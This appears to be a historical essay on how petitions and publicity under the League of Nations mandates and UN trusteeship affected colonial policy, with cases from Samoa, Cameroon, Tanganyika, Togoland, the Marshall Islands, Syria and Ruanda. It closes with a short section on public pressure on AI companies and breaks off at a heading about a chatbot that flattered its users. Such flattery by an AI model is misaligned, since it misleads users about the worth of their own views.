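The Mandates Commission learned of the Bahais' mistreatment in Iraq from a petition. Petitions were the only formal way for people in a mandate to give the League their own account of their rulers. The League's Covenant did not mention petitions, but letters began to arrive soon after the war, and the Commission had to decide how to handle them. At its first session, in October 1921, some members feared that appeals would come "in considerable numbers", according to Hassall's *New Zealand, the League of Nations, and the Mandate over Western Samoa* (2017).

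### The League's rules

The League Council adopted rules for petitions on 31 January 1923. *Supervising Imperialism*, Hibbeln's study of petitions from the African mandates, reports that the rules largely followed a British proposal. Inhabitants had to submit a petition through the mandatory power, which was usually the government they were complaining about. The mandatory power had six months to forward the petition with its comments. If people wrote directly to Geneva, the League returned the letter and told them to send it through the mandatory power.

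Outsiders could write straight to the Commission's chairman, who decided whether their petition deserved attention, so a campaigner in London could reach the League more easily than a chief in the Cameroons. Members had asked for direct petitions to be allowed because they disliked giving governments complete control over the process.

Anker's study for the League of Nations explains that the Commission also had to reject petitions that were anonymous, that repeated a recent petition without important new information, that raised disputes a court could decide, or that were incompatible with the Covenant or the mandate. A request to end the mandate was therefore rejected as too broad, and a precise complaint about a plot of land might be rejected because it belonged in court.

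In 1926 the Commission told the Council that it sometimes could not judge whether a petition was well founded, and that in such cases it might have to hear the petitioners in person. It wanted the Council's views before recommending anything. The Council consulted the mandatory powers, which all objected. They argued that hearings would turn the Commission into a court, with the petitioner and the government as opposing parties. They also thought hearings would weaken their authority and help people who wanted disorder more than reform.

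The Council sided with the governments, although its rapporteur said the Council could allow an exceptional procedure if the usual sources failed. Members of the Commission could still meet petitioners privately. But the Commission had asked for a way to check what the governments told it, and those governments were in effect able to refuse.

### Land and self-rule in the French Cameroons

The Duala, a trading people on the coast of the French Cameroons, tested these rules repeatedly. Germany had expropriated some of their land in the town of Duala before the First World War, and France kept it as state property. In August 1929 several chiefs petitioned for its return, citing treaties they had signed with Germany from 1884, but their petition was not forwarded until June 1931. France replied that the German parliament had approved the expropriation in 1912 and that the Duala had rejected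 generous compensation. The Commission agreed that the matter was outside its competence, because the events predated the Treaty of Versailles.

A second petition, in December 1929, went much further. About fifty people signed a 17-page document in the name of a "Grande Assemblée Populaire" (great popular assembly). It criticised French rule and colonialism in general, and asked the League to end the mandate and make the Cameroons a neutral, independent country under League protection. The French commissioner, Théodore Marchand, wrote privately that a German agent must have drafted it, because the Duala were too lazy and unintelligent to do so. France officially replied that the petitioners had indicated nothing specific.

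Leopoldo Palacios, the Spanish member who had pressed Britain over the Bahais, examined the Duala petition for the Commission. He judged most of it inadmissible because granting it would have meant remodelling the whole political system and therefore the basis of the mandate. The Bahais had asked the League only to correct an injustice within the existing system.

The Duala then hired Vincent Ganty, a former clerk living in Paris, as their delegate in Europe. Between 1931 and 1933 he sent the League several petitions. One, 30 pages long, covered deaths on the railway works, plantation conditions, the labour tax and police corruption, and ended with a draft constitution. Another was about a poll tax protest in Duala at which a gendarme had shot several women. France answered that the shotgun had gone off by accident, that only one of the nine women was seriously wounded, and that it had reprimanded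 the gendarme. It called many of Ganty's other complaints too vague to answer, and speculated that he was a communist. In 1938 another Duala group asked for a class A mandate, with its explicit promise of independence. The Commission rejected the request without comment.

Some petitions failed even though they were specific. In 1935 M. J. Fortie, an American writer who had once owned a rubber plantation in Tanganyika, sent three petitions about British rule there. He argued that taxes forced Africans to work for white employers, and that this amounted to compulsory labour, which the mandate allowed only for essential public works. He also reported that officials fined people who did not grow cotton, and he asked for an impartial observer from a country without colonies. Britain denied the charges almost line by line and attached two annexes about Fortie's own activities. The Dutch member,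 Baron van Asbeck, was satisfied after reading Britain's "admirable annual report" and hearing its representative, so he had judged the complaint mainly on information from the government it accused.

According to Hibbeln, the League received just over fifty petitions about the class B mandates between 1920 and 1939, most of them in the 1930s, when earlier petitioners wrote again. The Commission rejected every request to alter a mandate. Hibbeln attributes this partly to the rules and partly to the members, who shared the colonial powers' view that Africans were not qualified to decide how their countries should be run.

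Hibbeln also found that local governments usually resolved narrower complaints, such as disputes over the use of land, before the Commission considered them. If so, the six-month delay had some value for petitioners, since a governor could avoid questions in Geneva by settling a dispute locally. This may have been the most useful effect of the League's procedure, but it is hard to measure because Hibbeln gives no count of these settlements and a governor might have settled some of the disputes anyway.

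### The Mau in Western Samoa

The Commission could do petitioners more harm than rejecting their requests. In Western Samoa, the Mau movement opposed New Zealand's administration and refused to co-operate with it. Its best-known leader was Olaf Nelson, one of the territory's richest merchants, who had a Samoan mother and a Swedish father. Samoans had demanded self-government before the Mau began. The Fono of Faipule, a council of chiefs, petitioned King George V for it in 1921, but Hassall found no mention of the petition in New Zealand's first report to the League or in the Commission's questions.

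By November 1927 the unrest was so well known that New Zealand's representative, James Parr, had to explain it in Geneva. He described Samoans as a simple people misled by an agitator, and said that Nelson really wanted to end the ban on alcohol and control the trade in copra, the dried coconut that earned the islands most of their income. The Commission sensibly asked how a man so unpopular could have so much influence. It also assumed from the start that Nelson had stirred up trouble under German rule.

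New Zealand had appointed a Royal Commission to investigate. *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods*, a book by the former official Newton Rowe, says that soon after the commission reported, the government announced it would deport Nelson and two other members of a citizens' committee (the editor of the *Samoa Guardian* and a leading merchant). Rowe, Nelson and the Anti-Slavery and Aborigines' Protection Society petitioned the League, as did a group of Samoans through a firm of solicitors.

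Nelson travelled to Geneva for the June 1928 session. In his pamphlet *Samoa at Geneva*, he wrote that he had a signed power of attorney to represent the Samoan people. But he had no standing to speak before the Commission, as the Press Association's *Samoan Mandate* reported. Lugard, the British member, tried to persuade his colleagues not to see Nelson even in private, but they refused. The Commission did hear Parr and Major-General George Richardson, who had governed Samoa from 1923 to 1928 and was the main target of the complaints.

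The Commission found, in a verdict reprinted in Rowe's book, that the petitioners had not substantiated any important charge and that none of their evidence showed a breach of the mandate. It said it could not "too strongly condemn" Nelson and his associates, who seemed to have acted more from personal ambition than for the public good. It mildly criticised Richardson's psychological insight and his government's uncertain attitude. But it mainly regretted that his administration had lacked the means to enforce the law, and it was glad to hear that his successor had them.

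The petitions therefore weakened the Mau's position in Geneva. New Zealand could now cite an international body's opinion that Samoans had no serious grievance, and the Commission stressed that New Zealand alone was responsible for law and order. The conflict continued, and in December 1929 police fired on a Mau procession in Apia, killing the high chief Tupua Tamasese Lealofi III and several others.

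New Zealand changed its policy only after the Labour Party won the 1935 general election. The new government sent a goodwill mission to Samoa in 1936, made peace with the Mau movement and allowed Nelson to return from exile. By then the Mau had largely paralysed the administration for ten years. The change of government and Samoans' refusal to co-operate explain the new policy better than anything the League did, since the Commission had endorsed the old one.

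Hassall is more positive about the League's influence. He argues that the Commission's scrutiny made New Zealand conscious of its reputation and gradually shifted its officials from an imperial attitude to one of trusteeship. His evidence comes mostly from the years up to 1927, when the Commission was asking for fuller information on schools, labour and finance. Those questions may well have made officials more diligent about schools or accounts, but the same officials then deported the government's leading critics. Perhaps the petitions helped Labour's case against the government. That would be a better argument for the League's influence, but it would need evidence from New Zealand's politics.

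### Direct petitions to the United Nations

The UN Charter expressly allowed the Trusteeship Council to accept petitions, and the Council removed most of the League's restrictions on them. The table compares the two sets of rules, using studies by Anker and Hibbeln and the United Nations survey of practice in the early 1960s.

| | League of Nations | Trusteeship Council |
|---|---|---|
| Route for inhabitants | Through the mandatory power | Directly to the UN or to a visiting mission |
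| Anonymous petitions | Inadmissible | Accepted and circulated |
| Disputes that a court could decide | Inadmissible | Normally inadmissible |
| Hearing in person | None | Possible, if the Council and the administering authority knew the subject in advance |
| First examination | The Commission, or its chairman for outsiders' petitions | From 1952, a committee of six governments, three of them administering authorities |

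The Secretary-General had to promptly circulate petitions in almost any form, including telegrams, to the Council's members. He could leave out only those that were "manifestly inconsequential". If a petition was very long, he circulated a summary first. A government could still comment on a complaint, but it could no longer withhold it for 22 months.

The Council soon struggled to handle the number of petitions it received. It divided them into "specific" petitions, which asked for action on a particular grievance, and "general" ones about problems it had already considered. It normally examined each specific petition individually and replied with a resolution. It read general petitions as background when it discussed the territory.

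In January 1960 the Council had 393 specific petitions on its agenda. It adopted resolutions on three. It dropped another 95 because the French Cameroons had become independent on 1 January, and left the rest unexamined for lack of officials from the territories. It also dropped 1,948 general petitions from the French Cameroons. At its next session, from April to June, it adopted 80 resolutions covering 448 petitions.

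Independence gave many of the general petitioners what they had asked for, but it did little for people with claims for lost wages or property. They had to start again with a new government, which might not accept responsibility for what France had done. The Council later also dropped the outstanding petitions from French Togoland, Tanganyika and the British Cameroons. An administering authority that expected to leave soon therefore had little reason to deal quickly with an awkward complaint.

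Having a petition examined did not guarantee much either. In 1961 the Soviet delegate argued that the examination of petitions had become "a mere formality", because the Council often just drew the petitioner's attention to the administering authority's comments. He was partisan, but his description of the replies was specific enough for other members to check easily. India, a less partisan critic, also wanted to abolish the petitions committee, though the reason it gave was that fewer petitions would be coming. The Council abolished the committee in 1962, when only three territories and ten petitions were left.

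From 1960 to 1966 the Council dealt with 536 petitions under its full procedure and 2,292 general or anonymous ones, not counting those it dropped. Almost nine in ten of the general or anonymous petitions concerned the British Cameroons, where people were about to vote on joining Nigeria or the former French territory. The totals show how eagerly people petitioned during a political campaign, but the UN survey did not count how many got what they wanted.

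### The Meru evictions in Tanganyika

The Meru land case is probably the best-known petition from a British trust territory. In 1951 the government of Tanganyika moved Meru farmers off land at Ngare Nanyuki, in the north, under a plan that set the area aside for European ranchers. The farmers petitioned the UN in the name of the whole Meru people. Britain replied that they spoke only for the people of that area, and that the move affected 350 taxpayers and their families, not 3,000 families, according to the United Nations' *Petition from Representatives of the Wa-Meru Tribe Concerning Tanganyika*. The two figures may refer to roughly the same number of people, since 350 families could easily have had 3,000 members.

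The farmers had already lost their homes by the time the Trusteeship Council considered the case in July 1952. Hansard (1952) gives the text of the Council's resolution. The Council began by drawing the petitioners' attention to Britain's comments, a formula that the Soviet delegate later mocked. It then regretted the forcible eviction, urged Britain to pay compensation on a "generous scale", and said that Britain should not in future move settled African communities without their clear collective consent. But it accepted that the wider scheme benefited most Africans in the district, and did not ask Britain to give the land back.

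The petitioners took their case to the General Assembly. On 1 December, Kirilo Japhet and the lawyer Earle Seaton answered delegates' questions for the Meru Citizens Union, as the United Nations' *Fourth Committee, 287th Meeting* (1952) records. The committee, on which every UN member had a seat, then voted 32 to 17, with three abstentions, to invite Britain to return the land. The resolution still needed two thirds of the votes in the full Assembly, where the same result would have fallen one vote short.

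According to Hansard, Oliver Lyttelton, the Colonial Secretary, told the Commons that the trusteeship agreement gave Britain full powers of administration in Tanganyika. He added that every unofficial speaker in the territory's Legislative Council, including the senior African member, had supported the policy. When an MP asked whether Britain would at least take no further action until the full Assembly had considered the matter, Lyttelton would not say.

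Britain did not return the land. *The legacy of Japheti Kirillo and the Meru land case, politics*, an admiring article in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen, says that Japhet then consulted Julius Nyerere and other leaders of the Tanganyika African Association, the forerunner of TANU. With their support, he toured the country to speak about the case, which the article says soon became the rallying point of the nationalist movement. The historian Thomas Spear wrote that the eviction "rang the death knell for colonialism", according to an extract in nTZ's *Meru Land Case*.

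Spear was describing the eviction, which would have angered people even if nobody had taken a petition to New York. The petition probably added to the eviction's effect by giving Japhet a story of national interest. He could tell audiences far from Meru that he had put an African complaint to the world's governments, that most had agreed with him, and that Britain had ignored them. The petition's failure therefore helped the nationalists in a way that generous compensation might not have.

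### The Ewe and the Togoland border

After the First World War, Britain and France divided the German colony of Togoland between them, leaving the Ewe people split between the two halves and the neighbouring Gold Coast. In 1947 Ewe leaders asked the UN to unite their people under one administration. That December Sylvanus Olympio, a businessman from French Togoland, put their case to the Trusteeship Council in person, which he could not have done under the League.

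Britain and France refused to merge their territories as the Ewe had asked, but they made a much smaller concession by setting up a joint commission to make it easier to live and trade across the border. The petitioners kept returning to the UN, and governments there could not treat the border as settled.

The final decision depended more on events in the Gold Coast, which Britain was preparing for independence. In May 1956 people in British Togoland voted under UN supervision on whether to join it. About 58 per cent chose union, but the main Ewe districts in the south voted against. British Togoland became part of Ghana in 1957, and French Togoland became independent in 1960 with Olympio as prime minister, so the Ewe remained divided between two countries.

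The Ewe petitioners obtained direct hearings, years of UN attention and a supervised vote, none of which had been available to the Duala. But the UN also heard opponents of Ewe unification, who were numerous, particularly in the north. The petitioners were in the minority when the vote was held.

### Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands

The 1954 petition from the Marshall Islands is the most useful of the UN cases for judging influence, because American officials discussed it in confidential letters that survive. The United States governed the islands as part of the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands and tested nuclear weapons at Bikini and Eniwetok. On 1 March 1954, fallout from a hydrogen bomb reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, where people suffered burns, nausea and hair loss.

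On 20 April Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to have the tests stopped immediately. If the tests were judged absolutely necessary, they asked for precautions, safety instruction, training for local medical workers and money for anyone who had to leave home. The United States could therefore satisfy part of the petition while continuing the tests.

The Marshallese petition on nuclear tests split the committee of six governments evenly. Belgium, France and Britain supported a resolution that accepted further tests with precautions, while India, Syria and the Soviet Union opposed it, according to Gerig's *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*. The full Council adopted the resolution in July by nine votes to three. It rejected a Soviet proposal to call for an end to the tests and an Indian proposal to ask the International Court of Justice whether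 they were legal. A British minister told the Commons that the United States had accepted the recommendation on precautions (Hansard).

On 23 July Mason Sears, the American representative on the Council, wrote to warn Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that even America's closest allies might not defend the tests after a second accident. He also reported growing criticism in the Council over compensation for the people of Bikini, whom the United States had moved in 1946, and urged the government to settle at once with them and with the people of Rongelap and Utirik.

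His colleagues pressed the same points. In early August the deputy ambassador asked the State Department what it was doing (US Mission to the United Nations, 1954). Later that month the ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, told Dulles that the United States was vulnerable to charges that its promises were empty. Smith (1954), the acting Secretary of State, sent both men's letters to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the testing programme, and asked it to report its progress so that American diplomats could answer their critics.

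These letters are better evidence of influence than a public statement of concern for the islanders, because the officials were writing to one another privately. They wanted their government to keep its promises, and their main argument was that it would otherwise suffer in the UN. The petition gave them an argument to use against slower parts of their own government.

The results were more modest. In December the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) replied that it had greatly enlarged the danger area around the test site immediately after the March accident. The islanders had not yet petitioned, so their petition cannot have caused the change. The Navy and the Interior Department were still negotiating Bikini's compensation. The people of Rongelap and Utirik had to file claims within a year of the accident, and the Commission knew of none so far. It expected the Rongelap people to return home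 by May 1955.

In March 1956 the Rongelap people were still living on another atoll, and the United States was about to begin new tests. When a visiting mission came to Majuro, Marshallese leaders renewed their petition and assessed the results of the first one. They said that their request to end the tests had failed, but that the United States had met their request for precautions "to some degree". They also said that the Rongelap people had good food, housing and medical care, but that nobody had paid for the land at Bikini and Eniwetok. *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions* (McCool, 1956) circulated these papers among the members of the Atomic Energy Commission, so the islanders' complaints reached the people in charge of the tests.

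The United States answered the petitioners' requests one by one. It promised radiation monitors on 16 islands, plans for evacuation, and training for Marshallese medical workers in emergency measures. The training corresponds closely to what the islanders had asked for in 1954 and is the most likely practical result of the petition. The United States might have provided the monitors anyway, for fear of another accident, since the 1954 fallout had also injured Americans and Japanese fishermen. It admitted that the islanders had cause for dissatisfaction over land and said that the government had recently agreed on general terms for compensation.

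On 29 March, 20 days after the date of the new petition, the Council voted again to accept the tests, subject to precautions, and called for urgent steps to settle the land claims. India, the Soviet Union, Burma and Syria objected. A news agency reported that the UN had given the tests "its blessing". Like New Zealand in 1928, the United States could now cite a supervisor's approval of the policy that the petitioners had asked it to stop. It continued testing in the islands until 1958.

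### Political movements and reprisals

Pedersen argues that petitions to the League rarely won redress, but brought publicity and helped to build political movements. The first claim fits most of these cases, under both the League and the UN. Petitioners won a few limited improvements, such as the training in the Marshall Islands and easier border crossings in Togoland, but no ruling power gave up a major policy because of a petition.

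The claim about movements needs qualifying, because a group that can draft a petition and collect signatures is usually already organised. The Mau had thousands of supporters before the League considered its case, and its petitions resulted from its strength. The Duala petitioned for almost ten years without starting a wider movement that could force France to respond. Pedersen's argument works best for Tanganyika, where Japhet's tour took a local dispute to a national audience.

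The historian Meredith Terretta has studied the petitions that people in the French Cameroons sent to the UN in the 1950s, many with the encouragement of the Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC). The petitioners described local arrests, beatings and losses of land as violations of rights that the UN had promised to protect. Writing a petition could therefore connect a village grievance to a national campaign. Petitioning may have helped the UPC gain supporters, but it did not stop France from banning the party in 1955 and fighting it as a rebel movement. The party's rivals took power at independence.

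The petition system did not protect petitioners from reprisals, which Terretta documents in Cameroon. Ganty told the League in the early 1930s that the authorities were harassing Duala who had supported the 1929 petition. In the Marshall Islands, the American authorities reportedly suspended Dwight Heine, who had played a leading part in writing the 1954 petition, from his post as superintendent of schools after he helped to renew it in 1956. The League's rules required petitioners to give their names to the officials who might punish them, which probably deterred some people from petitioning.

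The UN reduced this danger by accepting anonymous petitions, but an official could not easily investigate a beating without knowing who the victim was. The Trusteeship Council circulated anonymous petitions but classed them with the general ones, outside the full procedure, so petitioners who withheld their names also gave up the chance of a separate answer.

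## Publicity and the reputation of colonial powers

News of some abuses reached Geneva through petitions. Missionaries, newspapers and members of parliament exposed others, often before the Mandates Commission met to discuss them. The Commission's criticism of a government mattered only if it reached people whose good opinion that government needed.

According to Greenberg's review of Pedersen's history of the Commission, the Commission was supposed to expose misconduct and shame the government responsible. People in the governing country might then protest, and the government might change its policy in response. Greenberg calls this mechanism flimsy at best. A government gives way only when continuing to defend a policy would hurt it more than changing it, and colonial governments were well practised at defending themselves.

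In the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), Pedersen described comparing the League's records on child slavery in Hong Kong, a colony rather than a mandate, with the British Colonial Office's files. She concluded that the League was affecting British policy. Officials moved to introduce legislation partly for propaganda and partly to fend off interference from Geneva, because they wanted to keep control of policy themselves rather than simply adopt the League's standards.

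### Who could put pressure on a government

Parliaments had the most direct influence on the colonial powers, but each had it only over its own government. A British MP could ask a minister about events in a mandate, and French deputies could bring down a cabinet.

Newspapers could spread a story much further, though the Commission did little to help them. Only two of its 33 meetings in the summer of 1923 were public, according to the League of Nations. In July 1929 The Spectator's *The Permanent Mandates Commission* praised the Commission as one of the League's "brightest jewels", but argued that questioning officials in public would do more harm than good. Reporters therefore had to wait for the printed minutes, which were slow for news even when they came out quickly for an official record. *Minutes of the Permanent Commission*, a New Zealand newspaper report, announced on 10 January 1930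 that the minutes of the previous November's session, which covered Western Samoa, were available in London, about two months after the session.

Missions and humanitarian societies could supply facts that no government had reported, and could keep asking about them after the newspapers lost interest. Missions had their own people in the territories, but they also needed land and permits from the local administration, which gave them a reason to be discreet.

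Rival states could protest through their diplomats or raise a matter in the League's Assembly, where every member had a vote. Greenberg thinks colonial powers sent some of their most senior politicians to Geneva to defend their record because they cared a great deal about their prestige among other Europeans. But a state with colonies also had a reason to be lenient, since the next complaint might be about its own rule.

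### The bombing of the Bondelswarts, 1922

The Bondelswarts lived in the south of South West Africa. White settlers had taken over land that had once been theirs, and the South African authorities made them work on it, according to *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face*, another review of Pedersen's book, in The Nation. When the Bondelswarts resisted in May 1922, the territory's administrator asked for aircraft. Smuts, whose plan had shaped the mandates system and who was now South Africa's prime minister, sent two bombers. The planes attacked the village of Guruchas on 29 May, according to the South African news site Daily Maverick.

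Eight weeks later, on 25 July, Colonel Wedgwood raised the attack in the House of Commons. He said one aircraft had dropped at least 40 bombs from a low altitude and fired 2,000 rounds at a party of 500 people. Winston Churchill, the Colonial Secretary, replied that South Africa held the mandate and was responsible to the League, so neither he nor Wedgwood had standing to interfere. Wedgwood asked whether Britain had a say as a member of the League. Churchill said he hoped Britain would find "something better to do" at the League than attack its own Dominions (Hansard (1922)).

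South Africa held its own inquiry, and the press reported its findings in April 1923. The inquiry accepted that the Bondelswarts had real grievances and said they had mistakenly believed the administration meant to destroy them. According to the Waikato Times' *African Native Revolt* (1923), it also thought the authorities should have warned them and called on them to surrender before bombing them.

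The Mandates Commission took up the case that July and August, more than a year after the attack. It worked from documents that South Africa had supplied, and sent its report to the Council with South Africa's comments. In Geneva, South Africa defended itself partly by claiming expertise from 250 years of contact with Africans, a claim the anthropologist Robert Gordon examines in *Performing South‑west African Expertise in Geneva*. The Commission still criticised South Africa. According to Greenberg, Smuts was astonished that a body he had helped to create would condemn the way white settlers were dispossessing Africans.

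The criticism had little effect in the territory. South Africa continued to spend very little on education there, and 90 per cent of that went to the white inhabitants, according to The Nation. The review also credits the Commission with a large part in South Africa's later isolation. This seems to overstate the Commission's influence, because UN sanctions began only in 1977 and apartheid explains them much more simply. The affair may have mattered more to the Commission, which used it to distinguish a mandate from an ordinary colony.

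The publicity failed largely because it reached the wrong people. Smuts's government depended on white South African voters, many of whom probably sympathised with the settlers. The politicians who objected most loudly were in London, and Churchill told them the matter was none of their business. South Africa's inquiry came closest to a concession. It finished before the Commission examined the case, but South African ministers already knew they would have to explain themselves in Geneva.

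### The bombardment of Damascus, 1925 and 1926

In 1925 the Druze leader Sultan al-Atrash began a revolt against French rule in Syria that spread quickly. Rebels entered Damascus in October, and General Maurice Sarrail, the French High Commissioner, had the city shelled. *Damascus*, a newspaper report from the end of the month, cites people who fled as saying the bombardment had lasted 50 hours. Sarrail later told a French parliamentary commission that "a few shells" had ended the revolt and prevented worse, according to *Druse Rebellion*.

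The story caused an outcry across Europe before a full account appeared in France. By 30 October, Paris newspapers were demanding Sarrail's recall, and the United States had protested that the French had not warned American residents before opening fire (*Tragedy of Damascus*). The next day the American ambassador in Paris cabled that Sarrail had been "officially recalled" and that a civilian would eventually replace him (Herrick (1925), in *The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State*).

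The Commission did not hold its special session on Syria until 16 February 1926, in Rome, three and a half months after the recall (League of Nations (1926)). But at its October meeting in Geneva, it had asked France for official comment on the protests it had received about the bombardment, according to TIME's *France Syrian Scandal*. It postponed its discussion of Syria until February and told France's representative that it was following events with "the greatest interest and anxiety" (League of Nations, *Permanent Mandates Commission* (1925)). French ministers therefore knew that they would have to account for Sarrail's conduct. However, the Paris newspapers and the American protest were more immediate problems and better explain the speed of the recall. TIME expected the cabinet to present Sarrail's removal as a change of policy, to avoid offending his friends on the French left.

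The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that in Rome the Commission had a detailed French memorandum and a petition demanding that France give up the mandate. The Commission also collected cuttings from the international press that February, which are in UN Archives Geneva's file *Syria* (1926). Members sharply questioned Robert de Caix, who had designed much of French policy in Syria. The American lawyer Quincy Wright thought France should lose its mandate, according to the summary of *The return of 'civilization'*, Pedersen's chapter on the crisis.

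In its report, published on 20 March, the Commission criticised Sarrail for his lack of sympathy with the population and his abrupt treatment of a delegation of Druze notables. It also complained that France had sent five high commissioners in seven years, and that tying Syria's money to the French currency had hurt the inhabitants. But it expressed confidence in the new civilian High Commissioner, the newspaper editor Henri de Jouvenel, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report of Permanent Mandates Commission on Syrian Situation Published* (1926). The Council postponed its reply to the Syrian petition at the proposal of the British Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *League Council Postpones Reply to Petition of Syrio-palestine Congress* (1926) reported. Britain governed neighbouring Palestine and Iraq, and may not have wanted to encourage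 such petitions.

Within seven weeks, on 7 May, French forces shelled Damascus again, allegedly killing 600 people and destroying 1,000 buildings. Members of the Commission put these figures to de Jouvenel at their June session and told him the attack was unjustifiable. They also accused him of refusing to negotiate until the rebels surrendered unconditionally, and said his administration had censored their Rome report, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency.

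The League nevertheless upheld French rule. Later in 1926, France replaced de Jouvenel, who had reported that Syria was still far from pacified (TIME). The Commission had complained about how often France changed high commissioners, evidently with little effect.

Publicity did lead to Sarrail's dismissal, but removing an unpopular general was an easy way for the French government to satisfy its critics. Negotiating with the rebels would have meant sharing power in Syria, and ministers preferred to defend themselves in Geneva. The second bombardment took place under the official whom the Commission had praised.

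### The famine in Ruanda, 1928 and 1929

The best account of the famine in Belgian-run Ruanda came from John Edward Church, an English doctor at the Anglican mission in Gahini. The poorest was in official reports, where Belgium would have preferred the famine to be documented. The mission had opened while Britain governed that eastern district, which it handed back to Belgium in 1923. Using Belgian and missionary archives, Cornet (2013) found in *L'ère du soupçon* that Belgium let the mission stay but refused it official recognition and new sites, hoping it would give up.

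In March 1929, after the famine had killed many people, Church appealed for money in a Ugandan newspaper. The Times took up the story in April, and newspapers in other countries followed. On 22 April an MP asked the British government about the "great numbers" of starving people crossing into Uganda. Ormsby-Gore, the former member of the Mandates Commission, answered that the Colonial Secretary was telegraphing the governor for a report (Hansard (1929)). Letters about the famine also reached the League that year, according to the archive catalogue *Belgian Mandate over Ruanda-Urundi*.

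Belgian officials took Church's appeal as an attack. They feared another campaign like the one earlier in the century, when a British consul, Roger Casement, and English-speaking missionaries exposed atrocities in the Congo Free State, the private colony of Belgium's king. Church wrote that "days of misunderstanding followed", and the mission and its Protestant allies in Belgium needed months to repair relations.

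Both Church's mission and the Belgian administration provided relief. The mission did a huge amount of work among the starving in the east, for which Belgium's prime minister and foreign minister later thanked Church, and the administration also asked it for help. Greenberg treats Belgium's own food relief as a concession to the Commission, but the newspapers are a more likely cause, because the Commission did not meet until July, more than three months after Church's appeal. The famine itself also gave Belgium a reason to act, since it could hardly govern a district whose people were dying or leaving for Uganda. To separate these causes, a historian would need to know when Belgium sent its first food supplies and what officials in Brussels were writing to one another in April.

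A later dispute gives better evidence that Belgium feared the Commission. In the 1930s Belgian officials kept blocking the mission's requests to open branches under African staff. The mission sent a memorandum to Brussels and threatened to appeal to the Commission. According to Cornet, this pressure improved the mission's position for a while. Belgium gave way before the Commission had said anything. The threat was credible because Belgium had known since 1929 that this mission could attract attention abroad. But the concession helped a missionary society to expand, and any benefit to the inhabitants was incidental.

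The famine also shows that publicity depended heavily on who happened to be present. Church's mission would probably not have been there if Britain had never governed the district. Belgium favoured Catholic missions, most of which worked closely with the state, so few foreigners in Ruanda had both a reason to speak out and readers abroad.

### Germany as a critic

The crises in South West Africa and Damascus both began before Germany joined the League in 1926. Germany resented losing its colonies in the war. Pedersen told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that the German foreign ministry followed the Commission's work obsessively and that Germany's entry was a sharp shock to the League. A German member joined the Commission in 1927. This outraged France, which refused to give German traders equal access to its West African mandates.

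In Greenberg's view, German delegates pressed for stricter supervision mostly because they wanted to limit British and French power. The Nation's reviewer thought Germany's new enthusiasm for self-determination in its former colonies was extremely hypocritical. But Germany resented losing those colonies, so it had good reason to read every report closely, and it protested at once when a mandatory power seemed to be moving towards annexation.

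In the late 1920s Leo Amery, the Colonial Secretary, wanted to unite Tanganyika with Kenya and Uganda under white rule, and Germany threatened to take Britain to the Permanent Court. *No Nazi Empire in Central Africa*, an essay on the site of Oxford's history faculty, attributes the plan's defeat to this threat, the Commission's steady opposition and political objections. Ormsby-Gore, Amery's deputy, had also been working against the plan inside the government. It is hard to say how much each contributed, but Amery faced a rival state that could go to court, which Smuts had not faced in 1922.

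Germany announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League. Until 1934 the full Assembly debated the Commission's reports, and the debates drew a good deal of press coverage. After that, according to Pedersen, only the Council reviewed the reports. She describes supervision in the later 1930s as running "on autopilot". The Soviet Union, which joined the League in 1934, might have replaced Germany as the hostile critic, but it regarded the mandates as a cover for imperialism and never wanted a seat on the Commission.

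Some territories still drew criticism after the change. The Arab revolt in Palestine, which began in 1936, was too large and too closely watched for the Council to contain the argument over Britain's response. Smaller territories had more to lose, because an Assembly debate might have been the only time foreign newspapers mentioned them. South Africa decided in this quieter period to stop spending general revenue on the native reserves of South West Africa, but its response to the Bondelswarts affair gives little reason to think that a debate would have changed its mind.

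### Approval as a benefit to the rulers

A government that values a supervisor's approval also benefits from getting it. Greenberg thinks colonial powers found the Commission useful, despite its occasional criticism, because it could make their rule look legitimate to other Europeans. Maiolo and Robson (2025), in *The League of Nations*, go further and argue that the League existed to preserve the dominance of the Western victors in a form that could outlast formal empire. They think the League's language of neutral expertise helped by making political objections look like ignorance.

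In Western Samoa, about 8,000 of an estimated 8,500 adult men signed a petition for freedom from New Zealand's rule, according to The Nation. The Permanent Mandates Commission dismissed it. Without the Commission's support, New Zealand would have had only its own word against that of almost every adult man in the territory.

Pedersen accepts that the system was colonial, but thinks it had effects its founders did not intend. In a passage that Maiolo and Robson quote, she writes that it exposed imperial rule to "an uncontainable wave of scrutiny" and so helped to bring down the European empires. On this view, a government that wants approval has to accept a standard that others can then hold it to. France told the Commission in 1926 that it would help Syrians to acquire the capacity to govern themselves. After that, it could no longer openly defend its rule there as simple conquest, and critics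 could accuse it of bad faith whenever it refused to negotiate.

Colonial powers sometimes had to make more concrete concessions to win approval. To get the League to accept Iraq's independence, Britain had to agree to share Iraqi oilfields with Germany and Italy and to promise legal protection for minorities, Greenberg writes. Nobody enforced that protection, so Germany and Italy gained more from Britain's need for approval than the Assyrians or the Kurds did.

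Other historians doubt that the League did much to end colonial rule. Mark Mazower allowed that the Commission might have helped a little by making international oversight respectable, but he asked how long the colonies and mandates would have lasted without the Second World War and American opposition to empire. Molly McCullers, who studies Namibia, argues that the vague status of a mandate could delay independence indefinitely. Namibia became independent only in 1990, long after most of Africa's ordinary colonies.

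Pedersen's claim is about what governments could justify in public. She does not say that the inhabitants lived better, and she told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that the mandates were not, as a rule, governed better than colonies. Her argument and the objection can both be right, because the same report might protect a government for a few years and later give its opponents a standard to use against it. Approval did the most immediate damage where it helped a government continue using force. Whether that happened in Syria depends on how ministers in Paris used the Rome report, which the French parliamentary debates in the weeks before 7 May 1926 might show.

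## Public pressure and complaints against AI companies

Foreign critics could embarrass a colonial government but rarely cost it money. An AI developer depends more directly on people who may disapprove of it. Users can switch to a rival, business customers can cancel contracts, staff can resign or talk to reporters, and investors can refuse further funding. Legislators can also pass laws, and courts can award damages. In 2025 and 2026, several developers changed a product or policy during a public controversy, and the order of events suggests which of these groups they were responding to.

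### Users and a chatbot that flattered them

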